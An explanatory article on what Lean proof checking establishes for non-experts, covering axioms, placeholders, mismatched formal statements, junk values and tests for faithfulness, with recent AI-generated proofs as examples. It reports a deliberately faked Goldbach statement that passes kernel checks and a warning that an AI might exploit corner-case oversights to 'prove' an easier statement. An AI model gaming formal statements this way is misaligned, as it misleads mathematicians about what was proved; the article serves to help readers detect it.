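# Checking a mathematical proof you cannot follow: what proof assistants verify for non-experts, and where verification stops

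## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to the reader

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. Users write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Computer scientists and mathematicians have built such programs since the late 1960s. Mathematicians and the AI systems that write proofs now mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

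For most of that time, the people who used proof assistants understood the proofs they were entering. In 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs that run to millions of lines, which nobody has read from end to end, and people with no training in the relevant field want to know whether to believe the results. A proof assistant can establish that a theorem has a valid proof, even for someone who cannot follow a line of the argument. But it checks the theorem as stated in the formal language, and a person still has to judge whether that is the theorem the reader had in mind.

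### Checking a proof and finding one

In his 2008 survey *Formal Proof*, John Harrison defines a formal proof as a proof in a "precise artificial language that admits only a fixed repertoire of stylized steps". One such step is modus ponens, which lets you conclude q from p and "p implies q". In its simplest form, a formal proof is a long list of lines, each of which is either an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or the result of applying a permitted step to earlier lines.

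Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. For each line, the checker finds the earlier lines it depends on and compares their form with the form the rule requires. The comparison does not depend on what the symbols stand for, so the same program can check a proof about prime numbers and a proof about stacking spheres without knowledge of either subject. Ordinary proofs have always been partly checkable in this way, even by people who could not have devised them. Harrison recalls that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes came across Pythagoras's theorem in a copy of Euclid, declared it impossible, and then traced it back from proposition to proposition until the argument convinced him.

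Finding a proof is a different kind of problem from checking one. Given a statement and a proposed formal proof, a computer can always decide whether the proof is valid. To find a proof, a program could try every possible one in turn. It would eventually find a valid proof if one exists, but otherwise the search would run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. So a theorem may go unproved for centuries until someone has the new ideas it needs, but once the proof is written out formally, a computer can check it mechanically.

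It also follows that the validity of a formal proof does not depend on who wrote it. The proof assistant runs the same check whether the author is a professor, a student or a language model.

### A short theorem, line by line

An introduction to Lean by ZIB (2024), a research institute for applied mathematics in Berlin, begins with the fact that the sum of two even integers is even. With the names changed and a proof filled in, the complete file can look like this:

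```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) :=
  hm.add hn
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, whose contents human experts review. According to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Authors can cite standard results from the library instead of proving them again. This file takes the definition of `Even` from Mathlib: an integer is even if it equals r + r for some integer r. It also takes a theorem that the proof will use.

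The statement comes next, starting with the word `theorem`. The name `sum_of_evens` is an arbitrary label with no mathematical meaning. The brackets list the assumptions: m and n are integers (ℤ is the usual symbol for the integers), m is even (an assumption named `hm`), and n is even (named `hn`). The conclusion, that m + n is even, follows the colon after the brackets. In English, the statement means that for all integers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.

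The sign `:=` ends the statement, and the proof follows. Here the proof is three words long and applies the Mathlib theorem `Even.add` to the assumptions `hm` and `hn`. By that theorem, if x and y are even, then so is x + y.

Lean then processes the file in stages, which the Lean Language Reference describes in *Elaboration and Compilation*. It first turns the text into a tree of symbols. The next stage, elaboration, translates this into a much simpler core language and spells out everything the author left implicit. Here, Lean has to work out that `Even.add` should apply to m and n, and that the plus sign means addition of integers. The result goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a formal proof is valid.

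The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of type "integer". To check the proof above, it looks up `Even.add`, puts m and n in place of x and y, and confirms that `hm` is a proof that m is even and `hn` a proof that n is even. The result is a proof that m + n is even, which matches the stated conclusion, so the kernel accepts it. If the author had written `hn.add hm`, Lean would have rejected the file, because that expression proves that n + m is even, a difference a human referee would not have noticed. To get from there to m + n, the author has to add a step applying the law that the order of addition does not matter.

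Some proofs contain only a calculation. LambdaClass's *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* opens with the theorem 1 + 1 = 2, whose proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity. The kernel computes both sides, gets 2 each time, and accepts the proof.

Authors of longer proofs rarely write out every step by hand. They use tactics, small programs that construct parts of a proof automatically. Tactics may contain errors, as may an AI system that writes the whole file, but their output must still pass the kernel, which according to Lean's manual "does nothing other than check proof terms". A faulty tactic can therefore waste an author's time without getting a false theorem accepted. The kernel is also a program, and it can accept a false statement if it has a soundness bug, such as the one described in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

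The arrangement protects the statement less fully than the proof. Elaboration translates both, and in principle it could translate a statement into something its author did not mean. A contributor to the Lean community's online forum, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive, considers this extremely unlikely to matter, because the kernel would still have to accept the garbled statement as well-formed and the author's planned proof would still have to prove it. That argument is reasonable for accidental mistranslations, but it doesn't cover an author who writes down the wrong statement in the first place.

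### Axioms and placeholders

`Even.add` has its own proof in Mathlib, which relies on other theorems, and those rely on others. The chain ends in the rules built into Lean's core language and in its axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three axioms, listed in the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* as `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Roughly, `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom on which that theorem depends.

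The list of axioms matters because anyone can add an axiom, even a false one. *The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's tutorial for programmers, adds the axiom 2 = 3. The kernel then correctly accepts a proof that 2 = 3, because the conclusion follows from that axiom. A check establishes that the theorem follows from the listed axioms, so a reader has to look at the list.

Lean also lets authors leave gaps while they work, by writing `sorry` in place of any proof. ZIB's version of the theorem about even numbers starts with `sorry`, which the student replaces with a proof. The introduction to *Mathematics in Lean* "proves" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line the same way. Lean accepts such a file so that the author can work on the rest, but it adds an entry, `sorryAx`, to the list of axioms. Somebody who checks only that the file runs could miss the gap.

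### Statement and proof

Mathematicians use "theorem" to mean either a claim or a claim together with its proof. In Lean, the claim and its proof are separate objects, and readers can make several mistakes by confusing the two.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Two lines of Lean define a statement named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean correctly accepts the definition anyway, since defining a statement does not assert that it is true. An author could also define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5. Lean's kernel will reject any attempted proof of either statement.

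Buzzard's slip is harmless because it makes the statement false, and the author will eventually find out that a false statement has no proof. A slip that leaves the statement true but much easier than the real theorem can go unnoticed, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Lean community's guidelines mention two ways this can happen. An author can write a complicated formula that has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's theorem.

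Because the statement is separate from the proof, a non-expert can leave the proof unread. Reservoir's *How to read Lean* advises readers of a theorem to ignore everything after `:=`. For example, Mathlib states Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes in one line: for every natural number n there exists a p such that n ≤ p and p is prime. A reader can skip the proof that follows, which uses the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 and is printed in full in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*. The reader still has to recognize that "there is a prime at least as large as any given number" means the same as "there are infinitely many primes", because Lean does not check that.

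The advice about `:=` applies to theorems but not to definitions. In Buzzard's example, the sign comes right after the name `FermatsLastTheorem`, and the entire content, including the mistake, comes after the sign. If the statement of a later theorem were just that name, a reader would need the definition to see what the theorem claimed. To know what a formal theorem says, a reader has to look up the definition of each word in the statement, then of each word in those definitions, until reaching definitions that somebody trustworthy has already checked. In the theorem about even numbers, this leads into Mathlib after one step.

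### From Automath to autoformalization

The idea that mathematics could be reduced to mechanical rules is older than the computer. Gottlob Frege published a formal logic in 1879, and in the twentieth century most mathematicians agreed that their proofs could in principle be written in a formal logic, though few thought anyone would do it. The French group that wrote as Bourbaki judged the project "absolutely unrealizable" because even the tiniest proof would need several hundred signs.

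Computers made the tedium of formal proof bearable. In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, one of the earliest systems for writing proofs that a machine could check, and in the 1970s L. S. Jutting used it to verify Edmund Landau's textbook construction of the real numbers. In Robin Milner's LCF, from 1972, only a small core of code could create a theorem, by applying the basic rules. The rest of the program had to go through that core, so an error elsewhere could not produce a false theorem. Later systems have kept this design. In Harrison's HOL Light the core is about 400 lines long, and Lean's kernel plays the same role.

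The four-color theorem is the claim that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and its flaw went unnoticed for a decade. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof relied on computer calculations too long for anyone to verify by hand. Georges Gonthier later removed doubts about the calculations by writing out the complete proof, including the calculations, in the proof assistant Coq.

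According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with 300 pages of mathematics and some 40,000 lines of computer code. Twelve referees studied it for four years before running out of energy, and were "99% certain" that it was correct. Hales was unsatisfied and set out to formalize the proof. The formalization took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines.

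Formal proof used to take so much work that it was reserved for a handful of celebrated theorems. It took less once AI systems learned autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Hales dates the change to the past year or so. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. had an AI system formalize the prime number theorem, though people had to step in whenever it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. By March, Math Inc. had formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, and in September Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, generated in 11 days.

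The eleven days are calendar time, the 20 years are human labor, and the theorems differ, so the two figures don't give a meaningful ratio. Still, formalization clearly takes less human labor than it did. The people who spent those years on the Kepler conjecture had to understand each definition before they could use it, so they would have had many chances to notice a mistake in the statement. An autoformalized proof may have had no such reader, and the Fermat proof is about five times as long as Mathlib. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* accordingly classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" ones, meaning proofs that may exploit any weakness in the system, and recommends the strictest checks for them.

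### Four questions and two kinds of reader

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Some people took the presence of Lean code as a guarantee. Others, pointing to a recent kernel bug, thought it showed little. Buzzard's post on Xena, published on November 12, was a response to both camps. It sets out four questions to ask before concluding that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it:

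1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, that is, does Lean process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof avoid exploiting a bug in the checker?

Nine days later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered the same four questions, in the same order, for the proof of that hypothesis. Asking what the code proves catches real failures even when the code compiles. Code can compile with a `sorry` or an invented axiom in it, or with the file containing the main theorem outside the build, so that Lean never checks that file. The theorem at the end may also differ from the one the reader inspected.

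How far non-experts can get with these questions depends on what they can read. Some are mathematicians from another field who can read Lean, such as an analyst faced with a theorem in algebraic geometry. Others, who may include a journalist or an engineer whose product depends on the result, can read neither the mathematics nor the code.

Either of them can check whether the code compiles, given the equipment. A small project takes one command, but a large one may require borrowing a computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A reader without such a machine can look for reports from people who have one. For instance, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) links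 to the scripts behind one set of checks so that others can repeat them.

A mathematician has hardly any advantage over a non-expert in guarding against bugs in the checker, since neither is going to audit the kernel. Both can run the proof through several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, and a false proof would then have to pass all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has included a single command for this since October 2026. The check need not be slow, as one of the new kernels can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

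To check whether the code proves the right statement, someone writes a short, separate file containing only that statement, and a program compares it with the theorem in the large project. A mathematician who reads Lean can write this file, or at least read it. Other readers can run the comparison but need someone else to provide the statement. If it is already in Mathlib, as the statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are, they can use that version.

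The remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and the two readers differ most in their ability to answer it. Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the zero in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem and would know to look out for conventions such as 1/0 = 0. The same person may be unable to judge a statement that depends on specialized definitions Mathlib lacks. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of such definitions, and judging them takes somebody who knows both Lean and the geometry. A reader who knows neither Lean nor the mathematics cannot judge the match, and no command can do it for them, so they can only find out who has examined the statement. For a statement in Mathlib, the library's maintainers have done so. For any other, the Lean community's guidelines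 require a Lean expert to confirm the match. Until one has, this reader can conclude from a successful check only that some formal statement has a proof, without knowing what that statement means.

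## Reading the formal statement

Kevin Buzzard's two-line Lean statement `FermatsLastTheorem` on Xena compiles but is false, because its variables can be 0. The statement needs the assumptions a > 0 and b > 0 for aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ to hold whenever n is at least 3. Excluding only the case where a, b and c are all 0 would not be enough, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. No assumption about c is needed, because two positive numbers cannot add up to 0.

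Mathematicians often leave such assumptions out of the informal statement, the theorem as written in ordinary language. For example, they may not say that Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive numbers, because anyone who has studied it knows this. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal statement, including any unstated assumptions.

To judge whether a formal statement matches the informal one, a reader can write down the informal statement with its conventions spelled out, then go through the formal one piece by piece. They check what values each variable can take, which cases each assumption removes, and whether the informal statement removes the same cases. They also look up how the library defines each function and technical word, and what value it gives a function where mathematicians leave it undefined. A mistake in any of the statement's supporting definitions,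 which are those its meaning depends on directly or indirectly, can change what the theorem means. Careful readers still miss things, so the last step is to test the statement by proving other facts about it in Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part ½. Mathlib's definition is one line long, apart from its name. The version below spreads that line out and adds a comment in English after each part:

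```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and s is not a trivial zero,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then s has real part one half
```

The three assumptions about s are in brackets, each with an underscore where a name could go. To understand the first, ζ(s) = 0, a reader only needs to know what ζ means.

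The second assumption, that no natural number n satisfies s = −2(n + 1), removes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) start at 0, so the excluded numbers start at −2, as they should. Without this assumption the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is −2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous web page that removes the clauses one at a time, includes a Lean proof of this. If the definition used −2n instead, it would also exclude s = 0. That would make no difference, because 0 is not a zero (ζ(0) = −½), but a reader would have to work that out.

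The conclusion is that the real part of s equals 1 / 2. In Lean, the value of 1 / 2 depends on the type of number. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1 / 2 is 0. Here the left side of the equation is a real number, so Lean divides in the real numbers and gets ½. Michael Stoll, who helped write Mathlib's theory of the zeta function, remarks in the Zulip Chat Archive that using one symbol for two incompatible operations is confusing.

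The remaining assumption, s ≠ 1, excludes a point where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. The Lean version has a value there, because a Lean function on the complex numbers must have a value at every complex number. Where mathematicians leave a function undefined, the library assigns a default value, which Lean users also call a junk value. The best-known example is 1/0 = 0.

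Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain that nobody chose the default value of ζ at 1. It arose from the way they built the function. They start with a function Λ₀, given by an integral, that has a finite value everywhere. They then set

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s), and

ζ(s) = π^(s/2) / Γ(s/2) · Λ(s),

with a correction at s = 0. Near s = 1 the term 1/(1 − s) grows without limit, which is why ζ has no value there. At exactly s = 1, Lean computes 1/(1 − 1) = 1/0 = 0, and the term vanishes. The factor in front of Λ equals 1 at that point, so Mathlib's ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1. A delicate calculation shows that this equals ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

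When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it lacked the clause excluding s = 1. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, spotted the gap in a discussion after a Twitter post. Nobody then knew what default value Mathlib gave ζ(1). If it had been 0, then s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been "trivially false", as Loeffler and Stoll put it. Mathlib now contains a proof that its ζ(1) is not 0, and Artificial Wasteland gives a Lean proof that the statements with and without the clause are equivalent. The clause is still useful because it lets a reader confirm that the statement is right at 1 without knowing anything about γ or log 4π.

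The rest of the meaning depends on `riemannZeta` and the definitions it uses. If someone had altered those definitions, the same line would mean something else, which is a reasonable worry about a large AI-generated project. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for this in the Lean proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on November 20, 2026. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files used by that proof matched the official copies byte for byte.

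Definitions that occur only inside a proof don't affect what the theorem means. A critic named Nielsen objected to Alpöge's proof because one geometric condition in it is just `True`, so everything satisfies it. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, confirmed that the condition occurs in the proof and explained why it does no harm. A valid proof can contain steps that contribute nothing, such as noting that 2 = 2. Schiller also wrote the hypothesis out in full, without the name `RiemannHypothesis`, and Lean accepted the released theorem as a proof of that version. But if one of the definitions that the statement depends on were `True`, the theorem itself might mean nothing.

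### Common traps

Johan Commelin notes in the Zulip Chat Archive that well-chosen default values save authors from checking many side conditions, though they can occasionally cause problems. They may make a false claim provable. In ordinary mathematics no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

Voss (2025), in *Documenting lean pitfalls*, asked other Lean users for traps to add to a guide. The examples below come from that discussion, with numbers filled in.

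| Expression | Value in Lean | Value a mathematician expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0, real numbers | 0 | none |
| √(−4), real numbers | 0 | none |
| log 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 − 5, natural numbers | 0 | −3 |
| 7 / 2, natural numbers | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 + 2 in `Fin 3`, the numbers 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| least upper bound of the real x with x < −3, written in the usual notation | 0 | −3 |
| distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) in `Fin 2 → ℝ` | 4 | 5 |

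The least upper bound comes out wrong because Lean computes it in two stages. For each real number x, Lean first takes a least upper bound over all proofs that x < −3. If x is 37, there is no such proof, so the result is 0, the default value for the least upper bound of an empty collection. Lean then takes the least upper bound of these results over every real x, including 37, and gets 0.

Subtraction of natural numbers is probably the easiest trap to exploit on purpose. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used it to build a fake version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A faithful version would require primes p and q with p + q = n. In essence, the fake one requires only that (p + q) − n = 0, which is true for natural numbers whenever p + q is at most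 n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even n from 6 upward, including 20. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, correctly, since the fake statement is true. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic and found that 3 + 3 equalled only one of them. Every symbol in the fake statement has its standard Lean meaning, so a reader who looked only for tampered definitions would have found nothing wrong.

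A variable can also have the wrong range, as in Buzzard's Fermat statement. The right and wrong ranges may differ only in whether an inequality is strict. Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, variants of the zeta function whose terms 1/nˢ have periodically repeating coefficients. One of its statements is that if such a function is zero at s, and the real part of s is strictly between 0 and 1, then that real part is ½. Artificial Wasteland points out that this would become false if the range included 0. For example, if the coefficient is 1 for odd n and 0 for even n, the function equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), which is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. That happens at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points with real part 0.

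Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem true for an empty reason. Arguments in analysis often start with a small number ε between 0 and 1. Suppose an author declares ε to be a natural number by mistake:

```
theorem surprise (ε : ℕ) (h0 : 0 < ε) (h1 : ε < 1) :
    RiemannHypothesis := by omega
```

A theorem that assumes a natural number ε strictly between 0 and 1 has a contradictory hypothesis, because no such number exists. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, finds the contradiction, and any conclusion then follows, including the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem is valid, but nobody can ever use it, because that would require such an ε.

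A hypothesis can also be consistent and still contain the hard part of the theorem. An author who cannot prove a difficult lemma may list it as an assumption, which leaves a correct but much weaker result. *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) avoids this in its Lean code, where the main theorems have no hypotheses and the results from analysis they depend on are proved as separate theorems. The repository also restates the main results using only Mathlib, so a reader can skip the project's own definitions.

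Sometimes a definition has the same name as the intended notion but a different meaning, as with the distance in the last row of the table. Mathlib's `dist` on lists of real numbers is the largest difference between coordinates, so a theorem about straight-line distance has to use another type, `EuclideanSpace`. Lean's display may not show such a difference. Voss gives an artificial example that assumes a second, arbitrary distance on the real numbers. Lean then displays an equation as `dist 0 1 = dist 0 1`, although its two sides use different distances. Kyle Miller, another participant in the discussion, suggests trying to prove such an equation with `rfl`. The attempt fails, and the error message prints both sides with the hidden parts showing.

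### Tests a reader can run or request

A reader who suspects one of these traps but cannot write Lean can ask the authors for formal proofs of other facts that should hold if the statement is faithful. Lean checks these proofs too, so the reader only has to understand what the additional theorems state.

The most informative facts are usually about the supporting definitions. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes how one large project handled them. It formalized a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze that certain groups, written Ext, are all zero. Defining Ext to be 0 would have made the theorem trivial, and a mistake in the definitions could have had the same effect. So the team added a folder of short examples for each notion in the statement, written for mathematicians with minimal experience of Lean.

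The folder contains three proofs about Lean's real numbers. The first shows that they form an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The second shows that any other such field is a relabelled copy of the reals, and the third shows that only one relabelling works. These three facts determine the real numbers completely, so readers don't need to study how Lean constructs them.

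The zeta function allows an equally strong test. Only one function is complex-differentiable everywhere except at 1 and equals the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s exceeds 1. Mathlib proves that its `riemannZeta` has both properties, so a reader can check the definition without understanding Λ₀ or the gamma function. Loeffler and Stoll also list proofs of well-known facts such as ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's formula for ζ as a product over the primes. A single value is weaker evidence, because infinitely many functions equal π²/6 at 2, but most typing errors in the definition would have changed that value.

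Trying to prove the negation of a statement is often quick. For Buzzard's version of Fermat it takes one line:

```
example : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof assumes the statement, applies it to the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 3, and gets a contradiction. If mathematicians already know that a theorem is true, a proof of the negation of its formal statement shows that the formal statement is wrong. For an open conjecture, a surprisingly short proof or disproof is more likely to have exposed a slip in the formal statement than to have settled the question. If nobody finds a proof of the negation, that is stronger evidence for the formal statement the harder they tried. The test also can't detect slips that make a statement true too easily, such as the ones in `surprise` and the fake Goldbach conjecture.

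Someone can show that a theorem's hypotheses don't contradict each other by exhibiting an object that satisfies all of them. For `surprise`, they would have to name a natural number between 0 and 1, and they would discover the mistake at once. One example may not be enough, though. If a theorem is meant to cover a large class of groups and the only example given is the group with a single element, the hypotheses may exclude every interesting group. A reader should ask for the examples a specialist would think of first.

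It also helps to have two different statements of the theorem, preferably written by different people, and a proof that they are equivalent. A mistake in one would then survive only if the other had an equivalent mistake. Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich formalized the Riemann hypothesis in 2020 using the series η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which equals (1 − 2^(1−s))ζ(s). This series converges whenever the real part of s is positive, so their version doesn't need most of the machinery behind `riemannZeta`. However, the factor 1 − 2^(1−s) is zero at infinitely many points with real part 1, and the statement has to exclude them. Loeffler and Stoll thought it would be interesting to prove the two versions equivalent, but had not attempted it.

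This test needs more care once a theorem has been proved. Two true statements are always logically equivalent, so if the Riemann hypothesis were proved, Lean would accept a proof that it is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. A proof of equivalence therefore counts as evidence only if it does not use a proof of the theorem. Artificial Wasteland meets this condition because its Lean file imports Mathlib and does not use Alpöge's proof.

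### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because Mathlib already contained the work needed to define the zeta function, ζ. Loeffler and Stoll count about 900 lines for the theta function that appears in the definition of ζ, and another 3,300 for extending Dirichlet L-functions beyond the region where their series converge. Most of those lines are proofs, and Mathlib's reviewers have read them. A reader who trusts the library can accept that `riemannZeta` means ζ without checking its definition.

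A reader has to go much further for the Hodge conjecture. It concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex space. Each shape has a cohomology, a collection of vector spaces that record its holes. Each smaller shape inside it that is also defined by polynomial equations determines an element of the cohomology. The conjecture is that all elements of a particular kind, the Hodge classes, are combinations of these elements. Mathlib lacks several of the notions involved, including the cycle class map, which takes each smaller shape to its element of the cohomology.

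In November 2026 somebody proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture for *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean. Xena reports that the statement relies on 10,000 or more lines of supporting definitions, and a mistake in them could make it false or trivially true. If the cycle class map took every shape to zero, the formal conjecture would imply that there are no Hodge classes other than zero, which is false. If the cohomology itself always came out as zero, the conjecture would be trivially true. *Formal Conjectures* warns that it is hard to formalize statements accurately without proofs. Someone who writes only a statement doesn't get the feedback of using its definitions in a proof, which often reveals mistakes in them.

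The third case, the classification of finite simple groups, comes with a proof. Groups are collections of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite ones. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the AI company Axiom, gives the complete list. It contains the cyclic groups whose number of elements is prime, the alternating groups on five or more symbols, sixteen infinite families known as groups of Lie type, and 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom used dozens of AI agents to formalize it in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

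The formal statement is only a few lines long, but the file that contains it imports over 250,000 lines from a library called Tau Ceti. According to Xena, about 5,600 of those lines, or roughly 2%, contain the relevant definitions. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not have. Readers can't rely on Mathlib's reputation when judging these lines, because they belong to Tau Ceti, where AI systems write and review the code while humans set the direction and can report problems.

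Software can help a reader find the definitions that matter. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of research papers that AI has formalized, lets readers click through from a statement to its definitions. The catalogue still carries a notice that a human must check whether the statements are faithful.

### When a proof is evidence for the statement

As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups in Tau Ceti. He thought Axiom's proof was by far the strongest evidence that its formal statement was right. For the classification, this argument is better than it looks, although it sounds circular because Lean accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

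The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. Suppose the AI had mistyped the definition of the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, so that it described some other group. The real M₁₁ would still be a finite simple group, but it would be missing from the list. The formal statement would then be false, and nobody could have proved it unless the checker had a bug.

This reasoning covers all the sporadic groups at once. Suppose that each of the 26 sporadic entries on the formal list describes exactly one group, and that the infinite families contain none of the real sporadic groups. Each of the 26 real groups must then match a different one of the 26 entries, so none of the entries can be wrong. A reader who has checked the outline of the list can therefore accept the sporadic entries without following the individual constructions, which hardly anybody is qualified to check.

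A proof gives no such protection against a list that is too broad. If the definition of "group of Lie type" were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, but worthless. The theorem would also be easier to prove if the definition of "simple" were too strict, because there would be fewer groups to account for. The length of the proof is some evidence against both errors. Axiom's agents followed the published argument and had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from it, which suggests that they were proving something about as hard as the real theorem. But agents told to follow a published proof may never look for a shortcut, so a reader should still inspect the definitions of the families.

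A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be almost no evidence that the formal statement is right. If Mathlib had defined ζ(s) to be 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros and the hypothesis would hold automatically. The evidence that `riemannZeta` is the right function comes from the theorems Mathlib proves about it. After their own experience with ζ(1), Loeffler and Stoll warned in 2025 that an AI system searching for any proof it could find might exploit an oversight in some corner case to prove or disprove a much easier statement, and that mathematicians would believe it had settled the conjecture.

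More direct tests of the classification are possible. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, gave a human-written Lean statement of the theorem that explicitly defines most of the sporadic groups but omits proofs. Somebody could update it and compare it with Axiom's statement. Another option is to prove known facts about the groups themselves. A commenter in the Zulip Chat Archive predicted in 2024 that defining the sporadic groups would be easy and proving anything about the definitions much harder. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, has since proved that fifteen of the 26 are simple and have the right number of elements. Those two facts are enough to identify a sporadic group, because no other simple group has the same number of elements. Höhn's atlas omits the other eleven, including the largest, the Monster. Its definitions are also separate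 from those in Tau Ceti, so somebody would have to prove that the two sets of groups match.

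## How often formal statements miss the intended meaning

Several teams have rechecked collections of formal statements and counted those that miss the intended meaning. Their results range from about one entry in seven to more than half, though the collections differ and the teams did not all count the same things. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems.

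### Two benchmarks re-examined

miniF2F is a benchmark of 488 problems from mathematical competitions, each stated in English and in Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the two versions by hand and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems had no proof at all as they stood, because of slips such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function.

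Many other statements were too easy. Some left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption. Others covered only non-negative real numbers when the problem was about all real numbers. When a competition problem asked for a number, the Lean statement sometimes included the answer, so an AI system working from it only has to prove the answer correct, while a contestant would also have to find it.

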